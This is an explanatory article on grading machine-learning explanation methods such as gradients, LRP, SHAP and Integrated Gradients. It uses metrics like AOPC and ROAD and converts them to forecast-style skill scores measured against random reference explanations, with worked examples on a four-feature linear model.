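# Comparing explanation methods for machine learning with normalised skill scores and random reference explanations

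## What explanation methods are graded on, and why the grades cannot be compared directly

An explanation method takes a trained machine learning model and one of its inputs and describes what drove the output. Researchers in explainable AI (XAI) have built dozens of these methods because a deep neural network computes its output from thousands or millions of learned weights, and people can't tell the reason for an output by reading the weights directly. A doctor may want to know which part of a scan led to a diagnosis, or a climate scientist which region of the globe led a network to assign a temperature map to the 2060s.

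Different methods often explain the same prediction differently, so researchers have built metrics to grade the explanations. These metrics use different scales, and a higher score is better on some but worse on others. A skill score, which comes from weather forecasting, puts the grades on one scale by measuring how much a method improves on an uninformative explanation, usually a random one.

### Attribution maps and the two families of methods

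Most explanation methods in common use return an attribution map, which gives each input feature (a pixel, a word, a grid cell) a number for its importance. Suppose a model reads the temperature at four places, each written as a departure from its long-term average, and computes a score for the 2060s:

f(x) = 2x₁ + 3x₂ + 1x₃ + 4x₄

For the input x = (3, 1, 1, 0) the score is 10. Place 4 sits exactly at its average.

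Two attribution maps for this prediction are both correct but rank place 4 differently, because they measure different things. The map (2, 3, 1, 4) lists how much the score would rise if each place warmed by one unit, and it ranks place 4 highest. The map (6, 3, 1, 0) lists how much of the score of 10 came from each place, and it ranks place 4 lowest.

Methods of the first kind are sensitivity methods. The simplest is the gradient, the partial derivative of the output with respect to each feature. SmoothGrad adds random noise to many copies of the input and averages their gradients, so that accidental fluctuations cancel out. In *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015) objected that a gradient does not explain a decision in the strict sense, because it shows what change would make an image more or less like a car but not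 what in the image is evidence for a car.

Contribution methods try to divide up the output itself:

- Input times gradient multiplies each feature's gradient by its value.
- Integrated Gradients picks a starting input, often all zeros, and moves in a straight line from there to the real input. It averages the gradients along the way and multiplies the average by the distance each feature travelled.
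- Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) begins at the output score and passes it back one layer at a time, splitting each neuron's share among the neurons that fed it. The total stays the same at every layer, so the pixel values add up to the score.
- SHAP uses the Shapley value from game theory, which is the average change in output from adding a feature, taken over all combinations of the other features. DeepSHAP approximates this for deep networks.

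On the four-place model all of these give (6, 3, 1, 0), provided that zero stands for an absent feature. They give different results once the model is nonlinear. Multiplying by the input also gives zero importance to any feature with value zero, as at place 4, however strongly the model would react to that feature. *Finding the right XAI method* (Bommer, Kretschmer and colleagues, 2023) raises this problem for climate data, where standardised values near zero represent ordinary weather.

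(The names are a trap here. Bommer and colleagues call the contribution methods "salience methods", while a "saliency map" is usually the absolute gradient, which belongs to the other family.)

### No true explanation to check against

Explanations usually have no answer key, unlike a classifier's predictions, which can be checked against labels. Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Quantus*, a paper on a software toolkit of evaluation metrics, point out that the field has not agreed on what a correct explanation is, or even on what properties one should have. Bommer and colleagues add that an exact answer key would require either perfect knowledge of how the model processes its information or a model built for the purpose. Even that might not be enough, because we know everything about the four-place model and it still has two correct maps, with place 4 at opposite ends.

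Human judgement is a poor way to grade explanations. Samek and colleagues stress that an attribution map represents what the classifier used, which may be the background of a photograph or the absence of a pen stroke. A map that looks wrong to a person may therefore accurately describe a model that relies on unexpected features.

These conflicts also occur in real use. Bommer and colleagues trained a network to assign maps of annual temperature to decades, then explained its prediction for the year 2068 with DeepSHAP and LRP-z. The two explanation maps agreed on Australia and much of the Antarctic. In other areas they had opposite signs, so the same warm or cool patch counted for the prediction on one map and against it on the other. They also differed over the North Atlantic, where a patch of cooling is a known feature of climate change. The ICLR tutorial *Quantus x Climate* uses that patch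 to show how the choice among five methods can lead to different scientific conclusions.

Krishna and colleagues named this the disagreement problem. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), they interviewed data scientists, 84% of whom said they encountered it in their daily work. According to *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023), practitioners who encounter it have little concrete evidence about which explanation to trust, if any.

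### Five properties and ten metrics

Researchers have no correct explanation to compare against, so they test explanations for properties that a good one should have. Bommer and colleagues test five properties, using two metrics for each.

Faithfulness is how well the importance values match the model's behaviour. Changing a feature with a high value should change the output a lot. ROAD (short for "remove and debias") removes a growing percentage of the pixels, most important first, and fills the gaps with a noisy interpolation from their neighbours. At each step it records how often the model still predicts the same class. The score is the area under the resulting curve, which falls quickly when the importance map is faithful. Faithfulness Correlation masks random subsets of features and measures how the sum of the masked features' importance values correlates with the drop in output across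 the subsets.

Robustness is how little an explanation map changes when the input changes slightly. The Local Lipschitz Estimate perturbs the input, divides the change in the map by the size of the perturbation, and keeps the largest ratio found. Average Sensitivity instead takes the mean change in the map and divides it by the size of the input. A map that never changes gets a perfect score on both, regardless of what it shows.

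Complexity metrics measure how far a map concentrates importance in a few features, on the view that people find such maps easier to read. One of them, also called Complexity, converts the map into shares of its total and computes their entropy, which is zero when one feature has all the importance and highest when all features have equal importance. Sparseness computes the Gini index, a measure of inequality, over the same values. Neither metric uses the model's output, so a map with all its weight on one irrelevant pixel gets a perfect score.

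Localisation measures the overlap between the map and a region the user has marked in advance, such as a box around an object. Top-K takes the k most important features and returns the fraction inside the region. Relevance Rank Accuracy does the same with k set to the number of features in the region. Both rest on the assumption that the model used the region. If it used the background, an accurate map gets a low score.

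Randomisation is the only property for which a change in the explanation is good. The Model Parameter Randomisation Test scrambles the network's weights layer by layer and correlates the new maps with the original. Random Logit keeps the network unchanged and measures how similar the original map is to one explaining a class the network did not predict. High similarity is a bad sign in both tests, since a map that stays much the same when the weights are scrambled can't depend much on what the network learned.

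| Metric | Property | Range | Better | Best value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local Lipschitz Estimate | Robustness | 0 to infinity | Lower | 0 |
| Average Sensitivity | Robustness | 0 to infinity | Lower | 0 |
| ROAD (area under curve) | Faithfulness | 0 to the width of the removal range | Lower | 0 |
| Faithfulness Correlation | Faithfulness | −1 to 1 | Higher | 1 |
| Complexity (entropy) | Complexity | 0 to ln d, for d features | Lower | 0 |
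| Sparseness (Gini) | Complexity | 0 to 1 − 1/d | Higher | 1 |
| Top-K | Localisation | 0 to 1 | Higher | 1 |
| Relevance Rank Accuracy | Localisation | 0 to 1 | Higher | 1 |
| Model Parameter Randomisation Test | Randomisation | −1 to 1 | Lower | 0 |
| Random Logit | Randomisation | −1 to 1 | Lower | 0 |

The best values are the ones Bommer and colleagues use, and a few are conventions. For the randomisation tests, they take a correlation of zero as the target rather than the minimum of −1, because a perfectly reversed map still depends on the original. The Gini index approaches 1 only as the number of features grows; with four features, its maximum is 0.75. The maximum entropy also rises with the number of features, from 1.39 for four features to about 9.5 for the 13,680 grid cells of their climate maps. BEExAI, another toolkit, rescales entropy by the number of features to keep it between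 0 and 1, so two toolkits can report very different "Complexity" scores for the same map.

Knowing which property a metric measures does not tell us whether a higher or lower score is better. Hedström and colleagues mark faithfulness as higher-is-better and complexity as lower-is-better, but lower scores are better on ROAD, a faithfulness metric, and higher scores are better on Sparseness, a complexity metric. They warn of exceptions and tell users to read each metric's documentation. On the toolkit's PyPI page, *A toolkit to evaluate neural network explanations*, the developers add that the metrics' inventors have not verified the implementations, and that a metric may not measure what its inventor claims. Their example is the use of entropy to measure complexity.

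Two metrics for the same property can also disagree. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) compares three standard measures of faithfulness. Sufficiency is the drop in output when the model sees only the features marked important, comprehensiveness is the drop when those features are deleted, and infidelity is the squared difference between the change in output that the explanation predicts and the actual change. The paper shows that any two of these measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite order.

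### Pixel flipping and AOPC on four features

Pixel flipping is the oldest test of faithfulness and the easiest to work by hand. It removes features from most to least important, as ranked by the explanation, and records the model's output after each removal. Because a feature can't be absent from the input, removing it means overwriting it with a masking value, such as black, the mean or noise.

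In the earlier four-place model, with zero as the masking value, the contribution map (6, 3, 1, 0) gives the removal order 1, 2, 3, 4, and the gradient map (2, 3, 1, 4) gives the order 4, 2, 1, 3.

| Step | Contribution order: removed | Output | Drop | Gradient order: removed | Output | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 10 | 0 | none | 10 | 0 |
| 1 | place 1 | 4 | 6 | place 4 | 10 | 0 |
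| 2 | place 2 | 1 | 9 | place 2 | 7 | 3 |
| 3 | place 3 | 0 | 10 | place 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 4 | place 4 | 0 | 10 | place 3 | 0 | 10 |

Samek and colleagues condensed such a curve into a single number, the area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC. With L removal steps, and x⁽ᵏ⁾ for the input after k removals, it is

AOPC = [1 / (L + 1)] × Σ [f(x⁽⁰⁾) − f(x⁽ᵏ⁾)], summed over k = 0, 1, …, L

and then averaged over all the inputs in the test set. For the contribution map this gives (0 + 6 + 9 + 10 + 10) / 5 = 7.0. For the gradient map it gives (0 + 0 + 3 + 9 + 10) / 5 = 4.4. Higher is better, so the contribution map wins. (The average over all 24 possible orders is 5.0, which means that the gradient's order does worse than chance on this input.)

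Several details of the procedure change the AOPC score. The sum includes step 0, where the drop is always zero, and dividing by L instead of L + 1 would raise 7.0 to 8.75. Stopping early matters more, since the scores after two steps are 5.0 and 1.0, a much wider gap than after four. In their own experiments on photographs, Samek and colleagues removed only the first 100 regions of 9 by 9 pixels, 15.7% of each image, because they cared about how a method orders the relevant regions, not the rest. AOPC is also in the units of the model's output, so if the four-place model reported its score in tenths, both results would be ten times as large.

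Some papers call pixel flipping the Deletion metric and report the area under the curve, where lower is better. This is the same measurement, since each average output in the table (3.0 and 5.6) and its AOPC add up to the original score of 10.

### Three things called "baseline"

Readers of this literature meet the word "baseline" constantly, in at least three senses. Bommer and colleagues use all three within one paper.

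The first is the masking value, which replaces each removed feature. The Quantus software calls this setting `perturb_baseline`. Stassin, Englebert and colleagues (2023) tried black, white, random and uniform values in *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods*. The masking value is part of the metric, and it can determine which explanation scores highest. Suppose we remove a place from the four-place model by lowering its temperature by one unit instead of setting it to zero. Each removal then lowers the model's output by exactly the feature's gradient. The gradient map now scores 6.0 and the contribution map 4.6, which reverses their ranking even though the model, the input and both maps are unchanged.

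*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) derives a general form of this for linear models. The optimal methods include input times gradient and Integrated Gradients when removed features are set to zero, and are the plain gradient and SmoothGrad when uniform noise is added to each removed feature.

"Baseline" can also mean the starting input of Integrated Gradients, which is part of the explanation method. DeepSHAP needs a similar point of comparison. If Integrated Gradients starts from (1, 1, 1, 1) instead of zeros, it explains the same score of 10 with the map (4, 0, 0, −4), because it now compares the input with one where every place is slightly warm. Place 4 changes from irrelevant to strongly negative.

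The remaining sense of "baseline" is the reference explanation, an uninformative or deliberately bad explanation whose score is compared with those of real methods. When Samek and colleagues write "random baseline", they mean a random order of removal. The person running the comparison supplies the reference explanation, which is not part of the metric or the method, and a skill score sets its result to zero.

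The three can interact. If the starting input of Integrated Gradients equals the metric's masking value, as with the zeros above, the method and the metric represent missing features in the same way, which gives the method an advantage on that metric.

### Seven grades for the same two maps

The four-place model is small enough to work through for all five properties. For localisation, the marked region is places 1 and 2. For Random Logit, the model has a second class with weights (4, 1, 2, 3), and the similarity is the correlation between maps.

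| Metric | Better | Gradient map | Contribution map |
|---|---|---|---|
| AOPC, masking value zero | Higher | 4.4 | 7.0 |
| Faithfulness Correlation, masking value zero | Higher | −0.29 | 1.00 |
| Local Lipschitz Estimate | Lower | 0.0 | 4.0 |
| Complexity (entropy) | Lower | 1.28 | 0.90 |
| Sparseness (Gini) | Higher | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Relevance Rank Accuracy | Higher | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Random Logit | Lower | 0.00 | 0.90 |

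The gradient map scores better than the contribution map on robustness, because the gradient of a linear model is the same everywhere. It also scores better on randomisation, because the contribution maps of the two classes look alike, largely since both are multiplied by the same input. The contribution map scores better on everything else.

The contributions score 2.6 better than the gradient on AOPC and 4.0 worse on the Local Lipschitz Estimate, but these differences cannot be compared. The first is in units of model output. The second has no upper limit and depends on how the map is scaled, so doubling every number in the map would double it without changing the ranking of the features. Bommer and colleagues normalise all maps before scoring them, for every metric. Averaging the columns gives 0.88 for the gradient and 2.19 for the contributions, but these averages are meaningless because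 a high number is good in some rows and bad in others.

This makes it possible to report whichever score is most favourable. Seth and Sankarapu (2025), in *Bridging the Gap in XAI*, see the lack of ground-truth explanations as the central obstacle to comparing methods, and they list adjusting evaluation settings to get a desired outcome as one way to manipulate a comparison. Even without manipulation, a reader of the table can't tell whether an entropy of 0.90 is good for a four-feature map, or whether 0.50 on Sparseness is a large improvement on 0.25. To judge this, the reader needs the scores that an uninformative explanation and a perfect one would get on each metric.

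## Computing a skill score from a raw metric

A skill score puts the reference explanation at zero and the perfect score at one, then reports where a method falls on that line:

skill score = (raw score − reference score) / (perfect score − reference score)

Weather forecasters use this formula because a forecaster can be right most of the time without much ability. The online guide *Forecast verification* gives a made-up year of daily rain forecasts, of which 304 out of 365 (83%) were correct. Because most days were dry, someone who forecast rain at random on the same number of days would have got about 209 right. The skill score is (304 − 209) / (365 − 209) = 0.61, so the forecasts achieved 61% of the possible improvement over random guessing.

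In *Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics*, Wheatcroft (2019) credits the formula to a chapter by Murphy and Daan (1985), who proposed it for forecasts that give a single value, such as tomorrow's temperature. The reference forecast is usually climatology (the long-term average) or persistence (no change from the latest observation). The UK Met Office and the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts now include skill scores among their headline measures. Bommer and colleagues took the formula from that chapter and from a 1988 paper by Murphy on squared errors, and replaced the reference forecast with a random explanation map.

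The perfect score is "usually 0 or 1", according to the Bureau of Meteorology's *Australian Water Information Dictionary*, and Bommer and colleagues need only these two values. Write q for a method's raw score and q_r for the reference score. When the best value is 0, the formula shortens to

skill score = 1 − q / q_r

They use this version for six of their ten metrics. When the best value is 1, as for the other four, it becomes

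skill score = (q − q_r) / (1 − q_r)

In Wheatcroft's example of the first version, a forecast has an average error of 3 and the reference forecast has an average error of 4. The skill score is 1 − 3/4 = 0.25, which means the forecast's average error is a quarter lower than the reference's.

### Skill scores for the four-place model

We can convert most of the grades for the gradient map (2, 3, 1, 4) and the contribution map (6, 3, 1, 0) to skill scores. The reference scores below are averages over random maps with four values drawn uniformly between 0 and 1.

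| Metric | Reference score | Perfect score | Gradient: raw | Gradient: skill | Contribution: raw | Contribution: skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOPC, masking value zero | 5.0 | 7.0 | 4.4 | −0.30 | 7.0 | 1.00 |
| Faithfulness Correlation | 0 | 1 | −0.29 | −0.29 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Complexity (entropy) | 1.214 | 0 | 1.28 | −0.05 | 0.90 | 0.26 |
| Sparseness (Gini) | 0.271 | 1 | 0.25 | −0.03 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
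| Relevance Rank Accuracy | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Random Logit | 1 | 0 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.10 |

Two of these rows need a decision from the user. AOPC has no fixed best value, so the table uses 7.0, the highest score that any removal order can reach on this input. For Random Logit, Bommer and colleagues keep the same random map for both classes. The map correlates perfectly with itself, which gives a reference score of 1. (The Local Lipschitz Estimate is missing because its reference score depends on how much noise the user adds to the input.)

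Skill scores make the raw scores easier to judge. An entropy of 0.90 is about a quarter of the way from a random map to a map with all its importance on one feature. The gradient map's Sparseness of 0.25 is slightly worse than random, even though it is half the contribution map's 0.50.

A skill of 0 means the method did as well as the reference explanation, and a negative skill means it did worse. EUMeTrain's *Skill Scores*, a training page for forecasters, gives the range as minus infinity to 1 and adds that anyone with a negative score might as well use the reference. A positive skill is the fraction of the possible improvement over the reference that the method achieved, so converting it to the metric's units requires the reference score. In the page's quiz question, the reference has an average error of 2 degrees, so a skill of 0.25 means an improvement of half a degree.

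The lowest possible skill score depends on the metric and the reference, as *Forecast verification* notes. For Faithfulness Correlation, the lowest possible skill in the table is −1. For Complexity, the worst map gives all four places equal importance, and its skill is 1 − 1.386/1.214 = −0.14. The gradient map's −0.05 on Complexity is therefore more than a third of the way from zero to the lowest possible score, while its −0.29 on Faithfulness Correlation is less than a third. We can't compare the sizes of negative skills across metrics without knowing these limits.

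### Why units and direction drop out

Suppose someone converts a metric to other units, adds a constant or turns it upside down. All of these changes have the form q′ = aq + b, where a is any number except zero and a negative a reverses the direction. Putting the converted scores into the formula gives

(aq + b − aq_r − b) / (aq_p + b − aq_r − b) = a(q − q_r) / a(q_p − q_r) = (q − q_r) / (q_p − q_r)

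where q_p is the perfect score. The constant b cancels by subtraction and a cancels by division, so the skill score stays the same.

The skill score removes several arbitrary differences between versions of pixel flipping. Reporting the model's output in tenths or dividing by L instead of L + 1 does not change the skill. On the Deletion metric, where lower is better, the gradient map scores 5.6, a random order 5.0 and the best order 3.0. The gradient map's skill is therefore (5.6 − 5.0) / (3.0 − 5.0) = −0.30, the same as on AOPC.

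All three scores need the same conversion, which is easy to forget when using the shortened formulas. If a toolkit rescales correlations from [−1, 1] to [0, 1], a correlation of zero, the target for Random Logit, becomes 0.5. The formula 1 − q/q_r, which assumes a best value of 0, then gives the contribution map a skill of 0.05 instead of 0.10.

A nonlinear conversion of the metric, such as a logarithm or a square, changes the skill score. If two forecasts have root mean squared errors of 3 and 4, the first has a skill of 0.25 relative to the second. Using their mean squared errors, 9 and 16, gives the same forecast a skill of 0.44.

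Taking logarithms can also change which method has the highest average skill across several metrics, although it preserves the order of methods within each metric. Suppose a metric has a best value of 1 and a reference score of 100, and that method A scores 10 and method B scores 20. Their skills are 0.91 and 0.81. On a logarithmic scale they are 0.50 and 0.35, so A's lead grows from 0.10 to 0.15. If B leads by 0.12 on a second metric, B has the higher average before we take logarithms of the first metric, and A has the higher average afterwards.

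### Min-max scaling and z-scores

Two common alternatives need no reference explanation. Min-max scaling gives the worst method a 0 and the best a 1, and places the others in proportion between them. A z-score is a method's score minus the average across all methods, divided by the standard deviation of those scores. Like the skill score, both remove the metric's units. They can also make higher scores better on every metric if the user flips the metrics where lower is better.

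Their weakness is that each method's score depends on which other methods are compared. The example below uses two metrics where higher is better, the perfect score is 1 and the random reference scores 0.20. Method A scores 0.60 and 0.50 on them, and method B scores 0.50 and 0.60. The table shows the averages for A and B over the two metrics when we compare them alone, with method C (0.10 and 0.50), or with method D (0.50 and 0.10).

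| Methods compared | Min-max: A | Min-max: B | z-score: A | z-score: B | Skill: A | Skill: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| A, B and C | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.94 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| A, B and D | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.94 | 0.11 | 0.44 | 0.44 |

A and B are exactly tied. Adding C makes B the clear winner, and adding D makes A the clear winner, although neither C nor D beats A or B on either metric. A researcher could therefore pick the winner by choosing which weak method to include.

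Min-max scaling also hides how good the methods are, because the lowest scorer always gets 0, whether it is far better or far worse than random. When C is included in the comparison, it gets 0 on the first metric, but its raw score of 0.10 is below the 0.20 of a random map, so its skill score is −0.125.

Min-max scaling works on a metric with no known best value, whereas a skill score requires the researcher to choose one. Changing the reference explanation also changes every skill score. But all methods in a comparison share the same reference, and a later study can add methods without recalculating the old results.

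### Reference scores that are too bad or too good

When the reference is very bad, the methods' skill scores bunch together near 1. With a best value of 0 and a reference score of 10, raw scores of 1.0 and 0.5 become skill scores of 0.90 and 0.95. The second method is twice as good by the raw metric, but its skill score is only 0.05 higher. With a reference score of 2, the skill scores would be 0.50 and 0.75.

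The robustness results of Bommer and colleagues show this pattern. They redraw the random map each time they perturb the input, so the reference changes completely when the input has barely changed. All the methods they tested on their simpler network had skills between 0.85 and 0.93 against this reference. Two methods at opposite ends of this range on the same metric would still differ by about a factor of two in raw score, because a skill of 0.93 means a raw score of 7% of the reference and a skill of 0.85 means 15%.

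Subtracting the skill from 1 makes such differences easier to see. In the example with a reference of 10, this gives 0.10 and 0.05, which restores the factor of two. The squeezing of skills into a narrow range matters more when they are averaged over several metrics, because a metric with skills between 0.85 and 0.93 has almost no effect on which method ranks first.

When the reference score is close to perfect, small differences in the raw score become large differences in skill. If the perfect score is 1 and the reference gets 0.98, a method with 0.99 has a skill of 0.5 and a method with 0.96 has a skill of −1. The raw scores differ by 0.03 but the skills differ by 1.5, so this one metric can dominate an average across metrics. If the reference score is perfect, the formula divides by zero.

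This could easily happen in the randomisation tests, where the best value is zero and two unrelated random maps have a correlation near zero. If Bommer and colleagues had redrawn the random map in these tests, as they did for robustness, the denominator would have been close to zero, and negative on some inputs. Keeping the map fixed avoids this.

These tests can also give skills above 1, because correlations can fall below the best value of 0, to as low as −1. For example, a reference score of 0.5 and a raw score of −0.2 give a skill of 1 − (−0.2/0.5) = 1.4. If the reference is a fixed random map, which scores 1, a method that returned a perfectly reversed map for the second class would get a skill of 2, even though that map still depends on the original. Taking the absolute value of the correlation before computing the skill would give the method a skill of 0. Capping skills at 1 is worse,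 because the reversed map would get a perfect score.

### Averaging over many inputs

Because a comparison covers many inputs, researchers can either compute a skill score for each input and average the results, or average the raw scores and compute one skill score from the averages. The two procedures can lead to different conclusions about whether a method is better than random.

Take a metric with a best value of 0 and two inputs:

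| | Raw score | Reference score | Skill score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.50 |
| Input 2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | −1.00 |
| Average | 0.6 | 1.05 | −0.25 |

The average of the two skills is −0.25, which is worse than random. The skill of the averages is 1 − 0.6/1.05 = 0.43, which is clearly better than random. A second method that matched the reference on both inputs would get 0 under both procedures, so it would rank above the first method if we average the skills and below it if we compute the skill from the averages.

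The two results differ because they weight the inputs differently. The skill of the averages is a weighted average of the individual skills, where each input's weight is the distance between its reference score and its perfect score. In the table these distances are 2.0 and 0.1, so input 1 has 95% of the weight: 0.952 × 0.50 + 0.048 × (−1.00) = 0.43. Averaging the individual skills counts both inputs equally, but one input with a reference score close to its perfect score can then greatly lower the result.

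For nine of their ten metrics, Bommer and colleagues compute a skill score for each input and average the scores over 50 inputs. For the tenth, ROAD, the curve only exists for a group of inputs, so they compute one curve from 50 inputs and repeat this for ten draws. The ROAD skill scores give more weight to inputs with high reference scores, while the other skill scores weight all inputs equally.

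Skill scores computed separately for each input better reflect how a method does on a typical input. Their median is safer than their mean when some reference scores are close to the best value. Computing a single skill score from the average raw scores makes more sense when a one-unit difference in raw score matters equally on every input.

### How pooled forecasts can create skill

Forecasters have studied the pooling problem in more detail because they routinely combine forecasts from places with different climates. Hamill and Juras (2006), in *Measuring forecast skill*, imagined two islands where the weather is unpredictable, so that a forecaster can do no better than repeat each island's climate. They simulated 40,000 days on each island and tested forecasts of whether the temperature would be above zero. The skill should have been zero, but when they pooled the islands, all three skill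 measures they tested were positive, and the measured skill rose as they moved the two climates further apart.

In a simpler case, the event happens on 90% of days on one island and 10% on the other, and the forecaster always gives those probabilities. The Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 or 0), is 0.09 on each island. The pooled reference forecast is 50% on both islands and has a Brier score of 0.25. The forecaster therefore has a skill score of 1 − 0.09/0.25 = 0.64, despite knowing only how often the event happens on each island.

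The false skill comes from replacing two good reference forecasts with one bad one. It doesn't arise for explanation methods if the reference explanation is scored on the same inputs, because a method with the same raw scores as the reference then gets a skill score of zero in either kind of average.

A second experiment by Hamill and Juras applies more directly. They gave island 1 worthless forecasts and island 2 good ones, then made the temperature on island 2 more variable so that the event became more common there. They measured skill with the equitable threat score, which counts correctly forecast events after subtracting those expected by chance. When the event was about equally rare on both islands, the scores were 0.00 and 0.42, and the pooled score was 0.19, close to their average. When the event was much more common on island 2, that island's score was 0.53 and the pooled score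 was 0.50. Island 1 then had little effect on the pooled score because over 98% of the correctly forecast events came from island 2.

The effect was also large in real data. For 25 winters of rain forecasts across the United States, the pooled score was about 0.415. When Hamill and Juras divided the country into six groups by how often it rained and averaged the groups' scores, weighted by size, they got about 0.28. Most individual locations scored well below the pooled figure.

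They recommend calculating skill separately for groups of similar cases and then averaging, but warn that small groups give unreliable scores and outliers can distort the average. They also advise checking that the reference forecast itself gets a skill of zero before trusting other results. The same check can be done for explanations by running a fresh set of random maps through the whole procedure as if they came from a real method. If their skill is clearly above or below zero, something in the calculation is wrong.

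### Objections to the skill score itself

Wheatcroft has three criticisms of the skill score, and all three apply to explanations in some form.

A perfect score is often unattainable. Weather forecasters work from imprecise observations, so even a perfect model of the weather couldn't predict every outcome exactly, and a skill of 0.6 may be the best anyone could do. Similarly, the four-place model's maximum Gini index of 0.75 limits the skill on Sparseness to 0.66, so the contribution map's 0.31 is nearly half of the highest achievable skill.

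Skill scores from small samples are biased. Wheatcroft considers two equally good forecasting systems with independent, normally distributed errors and uses one as the reference for the other. The true skill is zero, but the expected skill score over N forecasts is

1 − N/(N − 2) = −2/(N − 2)

The bias is −0.25 for 10 forecasts and −0.04 for 50. It comes from dividing by a reference score that varies by chance. When the reference happens to do very well, the skill score falls far below zero, but it can't rise above 1 however badly the reference does.

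The same thing happens when someone scores each input against a single random map. Suppose the random maps for an input score either 1 or 3, equally often, and a method always scores 2, with a best value of 0. The method is as good as the average random map, but its skill is −1.00 against a map that scores 1 and 0.33 against a map that scores 3, for an average of −0.33. Averaging the scores of many random maps before dividing brings the reference score close to 2 and the skill close to zero.

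Wheatcroft prefers the difference between the raw score and the reference score, which has no such bias. The difference suits forecasters who use one measure with meaningful units, but it doesn't help someone who has to compare a difference in entropy with a difference in correlation.

Wheatcroft argues that skill scores based on different measures can't be compared directly, even though they are on the same scale. A skill of 0.25 can mean a 25% reduction in the average error, which is easy to understand, or a 25% reduction in the average squared error, which is not.

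This is a serious objection to ranking explanation methods by their average skill. The formula gives every metric the same zero and the same one, but it doesn't make the values in between equivalent, which is why taking a logarithm could change 0.91 into 0.50. The contribution map beats a random map on both Complexity and Random Logit. But to say that its 0.26 on Complexity is a better result than its 0.10 on Random Logit, we would also have to assume that equal steps in entropy and in correlation are worth the same, which the formula doesn't establish.

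## Choosing the reference explanation

A positive skill score means that a method did better than its reference explanation, so the meaning of the score depends on the choice of reference. A map that beats random numbers is better than a guess, but it can still lose to an edge detector. Beating an edge detector shows that the map contains something useful beyond the outlines in the image.

### What each reference controls for

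The simplest reference explanation gives each feature a uniform random number between 0 and 1, regardless of the model and the input. A method that beats this reference does better than chance, but the advantage could come from the model, from visible patterns in the input, or from how the method spreads its values.

A random permutation shuffles the values of the method's own map among the features. The shuffled map has the same range, share of negative values and concentration as the real one, so any difference in score comes from how the values are assigned to features. On the four-place model, shuffling the contribution map (6, 3, 1, 0) leaves its entropy at 0.90 and its Gini index at 0.50. Its skill on Complexity and Sparseness therefore falls from 0.26 and 0.31 to zero, which makes the permutation useless for these two metrics. Pixel flipping and the localisation metrics use only the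 order of the features, so for them shuffling is the same as drawing random values, unless the map has ties.

The permutation helps most on metrics that depend on the scale of the map, such as the Local Lipschitz Estimate. Multiplying a map by ten makes its raw score ten times worse, but the shuffled map's score also gets ten times worse, so the skill stays the same. The drawback is that each method gets its own reference, so a skill of zero corresponds to a different raw score for each method.

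A constant explanation gives every feature the same importance. It has the highest possible entropy and a Gini index of zero, so no explanation can have a negative skill against it on Complexity or Sparseness. It is a poor reference for most other metrics. Because it never changes, it gets a perfect robustness score, which makes the skill formula divide by zero. Its correlation with another explanation is undefined. It also gives no removal order for pixel flipping, so the result there depends on how the software breaks ties.

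Model-blind references control for regularities in the inputs. A Sobel filter measures how sharply the brightness changes at each pixel, producing a map of the image's outlines. A central Gaussian is a smooth bump over the middle of the image, whatever the image shows. If a method can't score higher than these references, its score could be due to objects having edges and photographers putting their subjects in the middle.

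The explanation of an untrained model controls for everything except training. The user gives the network random weights, applies the same explanation method, and scores the resulting map against the trained network's outputs. This builds on a pass-or-fail check by Adebayo and colleagues, which a method passes if randomising the weights substantially changes its map. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls this check necessary but not sufficient, since a method can pass it and still be uninformative for practical tasks. The best-known method to fail the check is guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that passes only positive signals back through the network. If its maps for the trained and untrained networks are nearly the same, its skill against the untrained reference will be close to zero, even if both maps score much better than random numbers.

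Adebayo and colleagues also proposed training a network on shuffled labels. Using this network's explanation as the reference would control for whatever a network learns by fitting images whose labels are unrelated to them. This requires a full training run, whereas randomising the weights takes almost no computation.

An untrained network's explanation is uninformative about the trained network, but it may be informative about the untrained one. In *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, Wang and Wang (2022) took an untrained copy of VGG-16, an image classifier, and altered photographs imperceptibly so that it would classify them correctly, which raised its accuracy from 0.10% to 99.96%. A map of that network may look strange and still accurately describe how it classifies the altered images, so the map's score against the untrained network's own outputs should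 not be treated as zero skill.

(The inverse explanation, which reverses a method's own ranking, is deliberately bad and serves to find out how low a score can go.)

### Redrawing the random map or keeping it fixed

Bommer and colleagues use a map of uniform random values as their reference. They draw a new map whenever computing a metric requires another explanation, except in the randomisation tests, where they keep the original map.

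They need this exception because robustness and randomisation metrics reward opposite behaviour:

| Random reference | Robustness metrics | Randomisation metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Redrawn each time | Very bad score | About 0, the best value |
| Kept fixed | 0, the best value | 1, the worst value |

A random map that stays fixed is perfectly robust, and one that is redrawn each time passes the randomisation tests. If either were the reference for the metric it does well on, a real method would have no room to improve on it. Bommer and colleagues therefore redraw the map for robustness metrics and keep it fixed for randomisation metrics, so that the reference lacks the property being measured.

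As a result, zero skill has different meanings across the ten metrics. The faithfulness, complexity and localisation metrics use one map per input, so redrawing the reference makes no difference and zero means "no better than noise". The randomisation tests use an adversarial reference with a correlation of 1, the highest possible, so zero means the worst possible result. No method can get a negative skill on these tests, and a skill of 0.5 is halfway between the worst result and the target.

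For robustness, the reference is close to adversarial, because a real method would have to be extremely unstable to change as much as a random map that is redrawn each time. Larger changes are possible, though. A map of zeros and ones that swapped every value each time would change about 2.4 times as much as the random map.

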